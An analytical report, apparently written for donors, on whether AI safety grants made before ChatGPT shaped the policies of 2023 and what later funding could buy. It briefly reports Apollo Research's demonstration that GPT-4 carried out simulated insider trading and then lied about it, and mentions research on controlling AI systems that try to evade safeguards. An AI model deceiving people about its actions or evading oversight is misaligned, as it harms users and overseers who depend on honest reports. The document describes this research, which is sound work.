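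Only later spending that uses the early work should count, though. A gift that trains policy advisers in Washington may improve later advocacy there without helping laboratory research, so the $400 million in the example could easily shrink to $40 million. An early gift can also make later money less effective, for instance by committing a field to a policy that turns out to be harmful.

The answer depends most on how much early gifts improve later ones, and the evidence for that is mainly success stories. For example, in 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS started with a class of five fellows and now trains around 100 people at a time. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field.

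An example in *Regranting in 2026* (2026) is easier to put into the formula. In August 2023, donors using Manifund gave $143,000 to start an organisation called Timaeus, which eventually merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. With the same invented values for growth and late dollars, the early gift has to make that $160 million only about 0.07% more effective to break even. But Manifund chose this example while raising money for more grants like it. If only one in a hundred such gifts leads to anything, the successful one has to make the $160 million about 7% more effective to make up for the rest.

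Under this formula, whether waiting was better also depends on what made the late dollar more valuable. Suppose that early donors gave $100 million in total, that each million contributed equally, and that a late dollar was worth 2 units instead of 1 partly because of their work. If their work caused the whole increase, each early million added 0.01 units to every later dollar, or 4 million units across $400 million of spending. Waiting was ahead by 1.6 million units, so their work must account for at least 40% of the increase for early giving to catch up. If more than 60% came from other causes, such as FTX's collapse, waiting was better.

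## How far organisations funded before ChatGPT shaped the policies of 2023

Early grants can only have made later money more effective if the organisations they funded did something useful once politicians took an interest in AI. The policies of 2023 are a good place to check this, because governments wrote most of them within about a year of ChatGPT's release, and journalists, senators and the organisations themselves left some record of who contributed what.

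We say that a policy needed groundwork only if somebody's preparation before November 2022 is visible in a particular text, person or idea, and it is unlikely that someone starting afterwards could have supplied the same thing in time. We rate the evidence "strong" where both conditions seem true, "partial" where only one does and "weak" where neither does. The last column of the table matters to a waiting donor because groundwork that a government paid for would have existed whatever AI safety donors did.

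| Policy or event | Evidence that groundwork was needed | Who paid for the groundwork |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting threshold, October 2023 | Strong | Mostly the US government, partly Open Philanthropy |
| AI policy work in Congress, 2023 | Weak | Open Philanthropy, among others |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Partial | Open Philanthropy, just before ChatGPT |
| First International Dialogue on AI Safety, October 2023 | Partial | Universities and Open Philanthropy |
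| UK AI Safety Summit, November 2023 | Weak | Open Philanthropy, among others |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Partial | Universities, AI companies and Open Philanthropy |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, December 2023 | Partial | European governments and the Future of Life Institute's donors |
| China's generative AI measures, July 2023 | Partial | The Chinese government |

Grants these organisations received in 2023 count as late money, even when the organisation was an old one, because a donor who had waited until then could also have made them.

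### The reporting threshold in the US executive order

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report to the government when they trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the total used to train a model is called its training compute. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models that learned mainly from biological data such as DNA sequences. Companies had to describe what they were training, their safety measures, and what they had learned from "red-teaming", in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous.

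*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law journal, calls the order the first living example of such a threshold. It is an attractive kind of rule for officials in a hurry. Developers can work out the figure before they start training, outsiders can check it afterwards, and a high limit leaves universities and small companies alone. The order's main limit was about five times the compute of GPT-4, so it applied to no known model at the time. To reach it, 10,000 chips that each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic speed for the best chips of 2023, would have needed

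10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days.

Jeff Alstott of RAND had presented both figures, 10,000 chips and 10²⁶ operations, to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) made six recommendations. Owners of computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips should report them to the government. Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations should protect them from theft and submit to independent safety assessments. Companies and agencies should have a legally safe way to tell each other about problems. The last two would require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and screen their orders.

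In a September 2024 letter to RAND, Ted Cruz of the Senate Commerce Committee argued that the order captured all six. This overstates RAND's influence. Alstott wanted independent assessors and a way to hold back unsafe models, while the order required companies to report test results. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had also recommended licences for advanced AI. The order did not create them, and doing so would probably have required a law from Congress. Still, the matching threshold is unlikely to be a coincidence.

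The match does not prove that RAND came up with the number. By Cruz's account, Matheny acknowledged days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House with the order. Politico later reported that RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on safety, whereas a RAND spokesperson mentioned only initial recommendations for some provisions. Alstott may therefore have been giving the Senate ideas that officials had already discussed with RAND. Scholars and AI companies also supported compute thresholds, and both 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ had been proposed. Without RAND's involvement, someone else might well have suggested a similar figure to the White House.

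RAND's usefulness owed little to the grants it received in 2023. Open Philanthropy's list of governance grants up to 2020 contains one to RAND, for work by the researcher Andrew Lohn. The next, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, was $5.5 million in April 2023, which Matheny used to start a policy training programme and a research fund. Politico reported another $10 million in May for work on biosecurity, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists a further $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order. The training programme began too late to have produced Matheny's Senate testimony of 8 March, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), or the detailed licensing plan that Alstott was circulating by 19 April.

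RAND had people with years of experience in government. Alstott had managed research programmes at IARPA, which develops technology for US intelligence agencies, and then worked on technology policy at the White House. Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists an even longer government career, including running IARPA and serving on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Brendan Bordelon of Politico told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that they went straight from the White House to a think tank still closely involved in federal AI policy, which he did not think was especially unusual in Washington. Their government careers meant that taxpayers had paid for much of the relevant groundwork.

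Before ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy funded CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Matheny founded. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records $55 million over five years, starting in January 2019. Open Philanthropy gave another $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records a further $38.92 million over three years. These grants total $101.92 million, slightly more than the $97 million in press reports. When CSET announced the last increase, it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports.

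Some of those staff went into government. Matheny joined the White House in March 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI, to help write the administration's AI policies. Open Philanthropy had helped fund CSET, but the government covered the cost of Buchanan's time at the White House by reimbursing Georgetown for his salary every month, according to documents obtained by the Washington Examiner.

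The White House would probably have found Matheny without CSET, because he had run a government research agency before he ran a think tank. Buchanan was a Georgetown professor on leave and might have come to officials' attention through his own work. CSET is more likely to have mattered by giving officials a wider choice of specialists and existing research to draw on.

Donors to CSET saw results before ChatGPT set off a surge of public interest in AI. Buchanan's best-known achievement at the White House was his leading role in designing limits on exporting advanced chips to China, which the US first imposed in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out.

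The reporting threshold is still the strongest evidence that earlier groundwork mattered. Someone new to the subject in early 2023 could have written a memo about computing power, but the White House would have been very unlikely to ask a stranger for draft text by the autumn. The threshold is only moderately good evidence for the value of AI safety grants, because most of the experience that made RAND useful came from government jobs.

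The rest of the order owed much less to these organisations. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarises provisions on privacy, discrimination, competition and jobs. On discrimination, officials could also build on earlier work, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but some of the people behind it were critics of AI safety donors.

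Compute thresholds then spread to other proposals, including the framework from Mitt Romney and his colleagues and California's SB 1047. People still disagree about whether that was a good thing. In KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face says the measure emerged in "good faith" but was already growing obsolete in 2024, because developers could do more with smaller models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the threshold, replied that some of its opponents simply wanted to avoid regulation.

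### Witnesses and fellows in Congress

Alstott was one of three witnesses at the September 2023 hearing. The others were Dewey Murdick of CSET and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large Washington think tank (U.S. Senate, 2023). Open Philanthropy had made grants to all three witnesses' organisations by 2020. Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said afterwards that Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Seven months later, he helped publish a framework for preventing extreme AI risks.

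Senators would have found witnesses anyway, since RAND and CSIS had advised governments for decades before Open Philanthropy funded them. Romney also seems to have been frightened before the hearing began. The hearing shows that organisations with early grants were easy to find when a committee wanted advice, but not that the committee would have heard something different without those grants.

The Horizon fellowships placed people in the offices themselves. They began as Open Philanthropy's own programme. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records $2,869,940 in January 2022 for the first group's training, mentoring and full-time placements. Open Philanthropy expected the fellows to start in early or mid-2022 and stay for six or twelve months, with a possible second term. Horizon, a non-profit that grew out of the programme, then took it over. When Horizon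 was a year old, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of its fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology and that placements lasted one or two years.

By October 2023, current and former fellows were working at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, as well as in Congress, but it is much harder to say what they changed. Open Philanthropy had said that fellows would draft legislation and explain technology to members of Congress, and at least two attended a closed Senate forum on AI that September. But *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* also reports that Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and that the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on matters related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on chip manufacturing and research. The committee was impressed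 enough to give that fellow a permanent job. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI, was working on his licensing plan.

Some of these offices had reason to play down the fellows' influence. Even so, Congress passed only one AI bill in 2023, so there is very little law that anyone could have influenced. Other programmes, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science's fellowships, also placed technical specialists in Congress. Those specialists could have provided some of the same help, though they were probably less interested in catastrophic risks.

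The fellowships are also poor evidence that groundwork must begin many years ahead. The first fellows were due to start within about six months of the January 2022 grant, which was possible because the programme could recruit people who already understood the technology. A donor who started in January 2023 and moved as quickly might have had fellows in place that summer. The difficulty would have been finding an organiser whom congressional offices trusted. Horizon's staff had gained some of that trust by placing the first group.

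The main benefit may have come after 2023. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. But Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, and people who apply for a policy fellowship probably already want a policy career, so we can't infer much from the figure about what the fellows would have done without the programme.

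Ten days before the executive order, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several wealthy AI think tanks had appeared in the city in recent months, most of them linked to effective altruism. They had donors and a receptive audience, but they had existed for only a small part of the time officials spent writing the order.

### The extinction statement and the scientists' dialogue

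On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The grant behind the statement came only a few weeks before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records an award of $5.16 million in November 2022. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, so Open Philanthropy had almost certainly made its decision without knowing what was coming. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records a further $4.03 million in April 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Open Philanthropy also gave $1.43 million for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition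 prizes, none of which has an obvious connection to the statement.

Writing a one-sentence statement takes few resources. The Center for AI Safety's contribution was to find wording that rival companies and famous scientists would all accept, and to persuade them to sign it publicly. This depended on contacts, but the Center had received its big grant only six months earlier, so that money cannot have paid for many years of building them. Most of the statement's authority came from the scientists who signed it, and Hinton's came from decades of research in universities and industry.

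If the Center for AI Safety had not organised its statement, the Future of Life Institute might have organised a similar one. In March 2023 it had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, which drew thousands of signatures but a more divided response than the statement. Open Philanthropy had given the institute grants every year from 2015 to 2018, and the institute received a huge cryptocurrency gift in 2021. The most likely substitute for the Center for AI Safety was therefore another organisation funded before ChatGPT. This makes the statement partial evidence that early funding mattered, though a well-connected newcomer could conceivably have organised it.

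The statement was a call for attention with no policy proposals, so in Kingdon's terms it helped to define the problem but did not offer governments a solution. Open Philanthropy stopped supporting the Center for AI Safety in October 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* lists a final grant of $1.87 million, enough to run the organisation for about a year.

Berger also gives Open Philanthropy's grantees some credit for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, where American and Chinese scientists met in October 2023. He compares it to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear disarmament. One convener was Stuart Russell, who leads the Berkeley research group that had received $11 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021. Others included Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, who had both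 won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour.

Such people can get a meeting with almost anyone in their field, so money was probably not the main obstacle. Early grants may have helped by making catastrophic risk a respectable subject for scientists to discuss, and by supporting people willing to organise the event. The two countries had other contact as well, and their governments both endorsed the Bletchley declaration within weeks. A meeting of scientists can prepare for official talks, but this one produced no policy, and who arranged it is much less well documented than RAND's work on the executive order.

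### The UK summit and safety institute

The British government announced its £100 million AI taskforce five weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot explain the UK's first big commitment. It may have helped bring about the second, a summit on AI safety that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on 7 June, eight days after the statement came out. But by then Sunak had also met the heads of the leading AI companies, and he wanted Britain to be a centre for regulating the technology as well as developing it.

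Two sources give safety organisations some of the credit for what followed, but they say little about what the organisations did and identify no decision that would have gone differently without them. Berger writes that Open Philanthropy's grantees contributed to the summit. Bordelon reported in October 2023 that researchers in effective altruist circles who focused on long-term risks "now largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. Berger's account is a funder's description of its own success, and Bordelon's is a single sentence in an article about Washington.

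The best clue to these organisations' influence is the term "frontier AI", which the British government used to describe the subject of the summit. It meant highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones already available. Researchers at GovAI and colleagues at other institutions and AI companies had used the term in an influential paper on regulation in July 2023. Open Philanthropy had been funding GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, since 2017, so the paper was partly a product of early grants. But OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic founded a "Frontier Model Forum" the same month, and British officials could have picked up the term from the companies as easily as from GovAI.

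The phrase was important because much of the Bletchley declaration was familiar. Christodorescu and colleagues found that nearly all the general issues it lists, such as fairness, privacy and human oversight, had appeared in earlier international agreements. They single out its attention to frontier models, including the danger that people might use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or lose control of them. AI safety donors had been paying people to study these dangers. But a government could have called the summit, and diplomats could have negotiated the declaration, without that work. Unless we learn more about who wrote the text, the summit is only weak evidence that the earlier funding shaped policy.

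Apollo Research, which had launched publicly only that May, made one of the summit's memorable contributions. It showed that GPT-4 could carry out insider trading in a simulation and then lie about it, without being told to do either. Apollo's founders already knew how to test AI systems, so the group still relied on skills that somebody had paid for earlier, but the organisation itself did not need a long history to get a hearing.

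The safety institute had a greater need for trained people, because its job was to test advanced AI models and few specialists had done that before 2023. Coefficient Giving says that its grantee BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has trained people who now work at the institute. The institute also took up research pioneered by another grantee, Redwood Research, on keeping control of AI systems that try to evade their safeguards. The British government has cited Epoch AI, a grantee founded in 2022, for its data on the computing power behind AI models.

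These examples come from a 2025 appeal to donors, and most of them concern what the institute did after it opened. They do not show that anyone had a plan for such an institute ready in advance. The government supplied the money and could hire from universities and London-based Google DeepMind. Early grants probably gave the institute a larger choice of staff and better methods, but it would be an overstatement to say that they caused the government to create it.

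### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. Only the Commission can propose an EU law, and the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament must then agree on the text (Arda, 2024, *Taxonomy to Regulation*). Because the bill already existed, advocates in 2023 could seek amendments to it instead of first having to persuade the Commission to propose a new law.

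The original proposal sorted AI systems by what people used them for, with strict rules for sensitive areas such as hiring and policing. This approach worked badly for a model that could write poems, screen job applicants and help with chemistry. The final deal of December 2023 therefore added rules for general-purpose models. Their developers would have to publish information about training data and energy use. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" would also have to test them, manage their risks and protect them from cyberattacks.

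The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If the American limit of 10²⁶ was five times GPT-4's training compute, then GPT-4 used

10²⁶ ÷ 5 = 2 × 10²⁵ operations,

or twice the European limit. The EU rule covered a model that millions of people were already using, while the American rule was for future ones. The two governments had evidently drawn on the same idea, but the Europeans did not simply copy Washington's number. Arda thinks that even the European limit is too high.

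The Future of Life Institute began urging EU lawmakers to cover general-purpose AI in the AI Act in 2021, well before the deal. National governments included it in the joint position they adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, having negotiated the text without knowing how famous chatbots would become. The main idea was therefore already in the bill when the public began paying attention, as Kingdon would have predicted.

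The institute's contribution is less certain. The Commission and its co-legislators hear from national governments, companies, think tanks and many other campaigners, and several of them had noticed the same gap. But in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with self-regulation, partly to protect promising European AI companies. The rules survived, but they were weaker than Parliament had wanted and included exceptions for open-source models.

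The early start was valuable, but there is no European equivalent of Alstott's testimony linking one organisation to a particular provision. A donor who arrived in January 2023 would have missed the chance to get general-purpose AI into the bill, but would still have had eleven months to support people working on the final text, including during the argument over how strict the rules should be.

### Policies that moved without AI safety donors

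For comparison, Chinese regulators finished their measures on generative AI in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT appeared. Christodorescu and colleagues attribute the measures to the Communist Party's wish to control public discussion without falling behind in AI. Companies must assess the security of their own systems and are liable for what those systems produce. If a system generates illegal content, the company must notify the authorities, suspend the system and retrain or otherwise modify it.

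Regulators relaxed the measures considerably between the draft and the final version. The draft required companies to guarantee that training data and outputs were true, which would have been almost impossible, and it covered research as well as public products. The final version dropped that guarantee and applied only to services that the public in mainland China could use, so a hospital or factory could use generative AI internally without following the rules. Concern for Chinese industry had much the same effect as company lobbying in Washington and Brussels.

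None of this depended on the organisations that Open Philanthropy and its fellow donors supported. Chinese regulators had already written rules for recommendation systems and deepfakes, so when chatbots arrived they had experience of regulating algorithms and a clear idea of what they wanted to prevent. This supports Kingdon's view that quick policies usually draw on old work, though here the government had paid for that work and needed no donor to sustain it.

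The eleven actions in the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI build on principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, announced in 2019 and that dozens of governments have adopted. The code covers dangerous capabilities in more detail than those principles do, and it includes models that copy themselves, which AI safety researchers have long worried about. Officials could have found the general principles without help from that field, but they would have been less likely to think of self-replication.

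Berger thought that policymakers would have been slower to act without Open Philanthropy's early work. These cases suggest that early work more likely affected what governments acted on than how quickly they acted. China moved faster than the US or the EU, but its measures dealt with illegal content, discrimination and intellectual property. The US order and the Bletchley declaration gave far more attention to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the subjects that AI safety donors had supported.

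The comparison cannot settle how much influence these organisations had. China's government would have cared about censorship regardless of how many safety researchers it consulted, and American security officials have their own reasons to worry about biological weapons. Alstott and Matheny had worked on such threats in government before Open Philanthropy gave RAND its larger grants. The influence of early AI safety funding is most plausible where the concern was specific to AI safety, such as a model escaping human control, and where people with that concern were already close enough to officials to help write the policies.

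## What money given after ChatGPT could and could not buy

RAND could help draft the US executive order because it employed people who had spent years in government. A donor arriving in 2023 could give to RAND or fund something new. The policy groups that opened or grew after ChatGPT's release show what money given that late could buy and how long it took.

| Group | Began | Money | Staff | Early result | Latest known position |
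|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | June 2023 | Needed $1.6 million a year by 2025 | AI safety volunteers, later former congressional staff | Published a model bill in April 2024 | Stopped most work in June 2025 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2023 | Just under $4 million from Open Philanthropy by late 2024 | An existing research team | Research on regulating computing power and AI companies | Active in May 2025 |
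| AI Policy Institute | August 2023 | – | Led by Daniel Colson | Opinion poll released at its launch | Polled voters on SB 1047 in 2024 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | By 2024 | Includes a large Good Ventures grant | People with long experience of policymaking | Built the largest team in its field | Apparently well funded in late 2025 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | By 2024 | Includes grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Advised by Dan Hendrycks, who leads its parent | Supported SB 1047 | Working on chip security and seeking money in September 2025 |

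The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was mostly an existing team with a new name. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy, turned its AI governance team into the institute (Rethink Priorities, 2023). It spent about $2.6 million on AI in 2023, 23% of its $11.4 million budget. Donors who gave to the institute in late 2023 were paying for more work from people already hired with earlier donors' money.

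Rethink Priorities also became the fiscal sponsor of Apollo Research, receiving Apollo's donations and handling its administration so that the new group didn't have to set up a charity. That probably saved Apollo months, which mattered because it had only half a year between its launch and its demonstration at the UK summit. By contrast, the Center for AI Policy was still waiting in May 2025 for the US tax authorities to approve the sister charity it was trying to set up.

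The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's parent had famous contacts and drafted the original version of SB 1047. But Open Philanthropy's support for the parent ended with the October 2023 grant listed on Longterm Wiki, so the Action Fund had to look elsewhere for money just as California took up the bill.

Americans for Responsible Innovation hired many of its people from ordinary Washington careers so, as at RAND, much of their useful experience came from jobs that AI safety donors had never funded. It worked on present harms as well as catastrophic risks, which gave it more to discuss with politicians who cared little about extinction.

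The AI Policy Institute seems to have needed the least preparation. According to Longterm Wiki, it announced itself and its first poll together in August 2023. Anyone with money can hire a polling company, and the results are useful within weeks. One of the institute's polls found that 56% of voters thought a significant slowdown in AI progress would be good, while 27% disagreed. But each further poll probably adds less, and politicians may discount numbers from a group that wants regulation.

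### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy is the closest example to a test of what money given after ChatGPT could do on its own. Four volunteers started it in June 2023, none of whom had worked in politics. Its founder, Thomas Larsen, had been a technical AI safety researcher. Jason Green-Lowe, who handled legislation and later took over from Larsen, had been a product safety lawyer and a data scientist.

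The Center for AI Policy announced itself on 28 August. In *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*, Larsen (2023) proposed a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems and track the hardware used to build them. Developers would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Larsen wanted to "harness the current energy to pass meaningful legislation this policy window". He also planned to tell politicians openly that he feared human extinction.

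In October, Larsen sent a comment to the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. Around that winter the group hired its first professionals, but much of the original team then left, leaving it short of staff again. Its early budget was small. Impala, a site that compiles charity data, lists about $301,000 for 2024, though the figure may come from a tax return for 2023.

The group published the first version of its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024. A year later it rewrote the bill to appeal to Republicans, with fewer government licences and more private inspection. Independent auditors would examine the most advanced models before release. A small federal office would check the audits and could block a model if it found the audit inadequate. Wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter, and the government would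 have emergency powers to stop a system that was escaping human control. People who had together suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue.

The group thought Congress would listen to little more than that. Congressional aides invited its staff back when they talked about compulsory audits, but gave them blank stares and soon ended the meeting when they mentioned a pause on superintelligence research.

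By 2025 the group's lobbyists included Brian Waldrip, who had worked in the House for more than 16 years, and Kate Forscey, a former technology adviser to a Silicon Valley congresswoman. In February 2025 the group brought student AI safety teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate what could go wrong with AI, and the Democratic congressman Bill Foster spent half an hour looking at their exhibits. Congressional offices also invited the group to suggest additions to the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen.

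All this cost little by Washington standards. Legis1, which tracks lobbying, puts the group's disclosed spending at $531,720 from the start of 2024 to mid-2025. Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024 alone.

The group grew slowly, and for most of its life this had little to do with money. In 2024 several donors promised six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that it took about an hour to raise a year's salary and 80 hours to find someone for the job. When he tried offering lower pay, the applicants had serious and obvious problems. The team did not reach its full size of ten until January 2025, 19 months after the group started. By then the 2023–24 Congress had ended and President Biden was about to leave office.

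Green-Lowe later wrote that Congress had arguably been ready to act in the spring of 2023, but that AI safety advocates had no concrete policy to offer and no network to promote one. His own group's history suggests that a donor who noticed this in June 2023 could not have fixed it in time. Donors could pay for experienced lobbyists and, separately, for people who understood AI risk, but the two groups needed time to learn from each other, and Congress needed time to get to know them.

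### Why its money ran out

The Center for AI Policy's *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025* asked donors to renew the center's budget and described federal regulation as the only reliable way to protect the public. Few did, and the center's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and six other funders or individuals turned it down. In May 2025 the center had about $150,000 in reserve and costs of $133,000 a month, so Green-Lowe appealed to the public.

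The appeal ran into a coordination problem. One would-be donor was unwilling to give alone, because a group's relationships with Congress are worth much less if the group closes. The donor would have joined others if nobody had to pay until their pledges reached a target. Manifund provided something like this, but its $50,000 minimum would have funded the group for only 11 days.

The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve to review important bills and support volunteers. It estimated that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

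Green-Lowe blamed donors who preferred research to advocacy. A former colleague added that more than ten fellowships trained people for AI safety research, while none trained them to be advocates. Funders also worried that a weak advocacy group would use up busy officials' time, or make AI safety a partisan issue. The colleague replied that good events create more interest and noted that Congressman Foster had since attended others, though one case is weak evidence.

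There is also considerable evidence that donors doubted this particular group. People familiar with its fundraising told the former colleague that it had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders also disagreed about strategy, and two founding team members left early. After these conversations, the colleague blamed the group's own mistakes more.

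None of the funders gave Green-Lowe a specific criticism. Some said they had better options, some that they no longer saw politics as an effective way to make AI safer, and some that third parties had advised against the group. A reader of his appeal warned that when every major funder has turned a group down, there is often a good reason that nobody will state publicly.

How much eight refusals should worry a small donor depends on whether the funders decided independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all groups in this position are good, and that any one funder rejects a good group 60% of the time and a weak one 90% of the time. If eight funders judge independently and all say no, the chance that the group is good falls to

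0.6⁸ ÷ (0.6⁸ + 0.9⁸) ≈ 4%.

But if they all rely on the same adviser, the eight refusals count as one, and the chance is

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9) = 40%.

AI safety funders know each other and exchange opinions, so the right figure is probably somewhere in between, but an outsider would have found it very hard to tell where.

Donors had not abandoned advocacy, or even blunt warnings about extinction, as the other advocacy groups show, and this helps to separate the two explanations. Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both supported Encode, a youth group formerly called Encode Justice. ControlAI, a British group that openly campaigns against superintelligence, expanded to the US in 2025.

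The Center for AI Policy probably lost funding mainly because funders had doubts about it, but it could not survive the loss because money for advocacy was scarce in general. A research group with the same weaknesses could have applied to many more funders.

### How one donor chose

Michael Dickens, who built the 2021 model of how fast donors should spend, publishes unusually detailed accounts of his own giving. By this report's definition he was a waiting donor, though he had not planned to be. He had worried about existential risk for more than a decade while giving to animal welfare and to research on which causes matter most. In November 2024 he decided that those giving choices had been a mistake, because he had let an emotional dislike of existential risk as a subject affect them.

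He also changed his mind about which work to support. He had thought policy even less promising than technical research, but was surprised that worries about AI killing everyone had become almost mainstream. He doubted, too, that researchers would learn to control superintelligent AI in time.

Dickens compared donations to research and policy with a rough model. In it, a donation to research makes a difference only if it brings total spending up to the amount needed to solve the problem. He guessed that solving it would cost $100 billion and that people would spend $1 billion. If he had been fairly sure of both figures, his gift would have had practically no chance of making the difference. But he was so unsure that the two ranges overlapped a lot, which gave research some value. Policy came out about three times as cost-effective, though research came out ahead if the problem had close to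 an even chance of being solved without government action. The inputs were guesses, and he had already chosen policy when he built the model.

He then looked at 28 organisations, spending no more than an hour or two on each. He generally avoided anything Open Philanthropy had funded, because he thought it favoured respectable groups that played down the risk of extinction. He ruled out CSET and thought it slightly more likely than not that the world would be better off without the Horizon fellowships. He saw no value in many of the organisations that early donors were proudest of, so he would not have agreed that their groundwork made his own gifts more effective.

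His favourites were small groups that he expected big funders to avoid. He ranked the AI Safety and Governance Fund first, for its plan to test cheaply which messages about AI risk people found convincing. PauseAI US, which organises protests for a halt to advanced AI development, was second, and the Center for AI Policy was third. He liked the Center's political experience and expected its frankness about extinction to make fundraising harder. He planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US and $5,000 to the Fund, and had already given $5,000 to PauseAI's global organisation.

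A reader objected that campaigning against AI companies could use up goodwill that might matter more later, when those companies decide how much of their computing power to devote to safety. The reader suggested that it might be better to prepare a campaign for that moment. Dickens became less certain, but he doubted that the companies would be open to persuasion then.

In May 2025 he also gave the Center for AI Policy $10,000 because he thought it was probably the best use of an extra dollar. His gift paid for a little over two days of its work, and the group closed the next month. He had put real effort into his choice but lacked private information that might have changed it.

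That September Dickens published a three-month review of the field, which Rethink Priorities had commissioned. Two of his four favourite ideas were talking to policymakers about extinction and writing legislation to prevent it. He argued that policy research works best when transformative AI is still a long way off, which he thought unlikely. However, he had no background in policy. His evidence that advocacy was neglected also included Green-Lowe's count of researchers and advocates, so his conclusions are not independent of Green-Lowe's.

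In November 2025 he planned to give another $40,000 to PauseAI US. Its protests had produced no big visible effect, but studies of large demonstrations had made him more confident that peaceful protest helps. He also liked its campaigns to get people to write to Congress, which he thought nobody else was running.

He still preferred political advocacy in principle, but most of his charitable money was in a donor-advised fund, which cannot support political groups. Until late September, he had not begun to look seriously at groups the fund could not support, and when he published, he still had too many unanswered questions to recommend one.

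Dickens found options in 2024 that hadn't existed in 2019. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, his second choice in 2015, was on his shortlist again in 2024 and 2025. By then it had moved from technical research to campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development. An early gift would have paid for research he came to doubt, but it would also have helped keep together a team he later wanted to fund.

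### Too few people to give the money away

Large donors can pay someone else to compare organisations, but few people have the experience to do it well. Open Philanthropy's programme staff only doubled while its catastrophic-risk grants grew more than sevenfold. Berger blamed this gap on slow hiring and the small number of suitable candidates in a field other funders had neglected.

Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team had shrunk in 2021, when all three people working on its grants moved to other roles. Ajeya Cotra took over in late 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and spent the first months on emergency grants to people who had lost money when FTX collapsed. In *New roles on my team*, Cotra (2023) estimated that Open Philanthropy had given about $25 million to technical AI safety in 2022 and could easily double that or more with enough staff.

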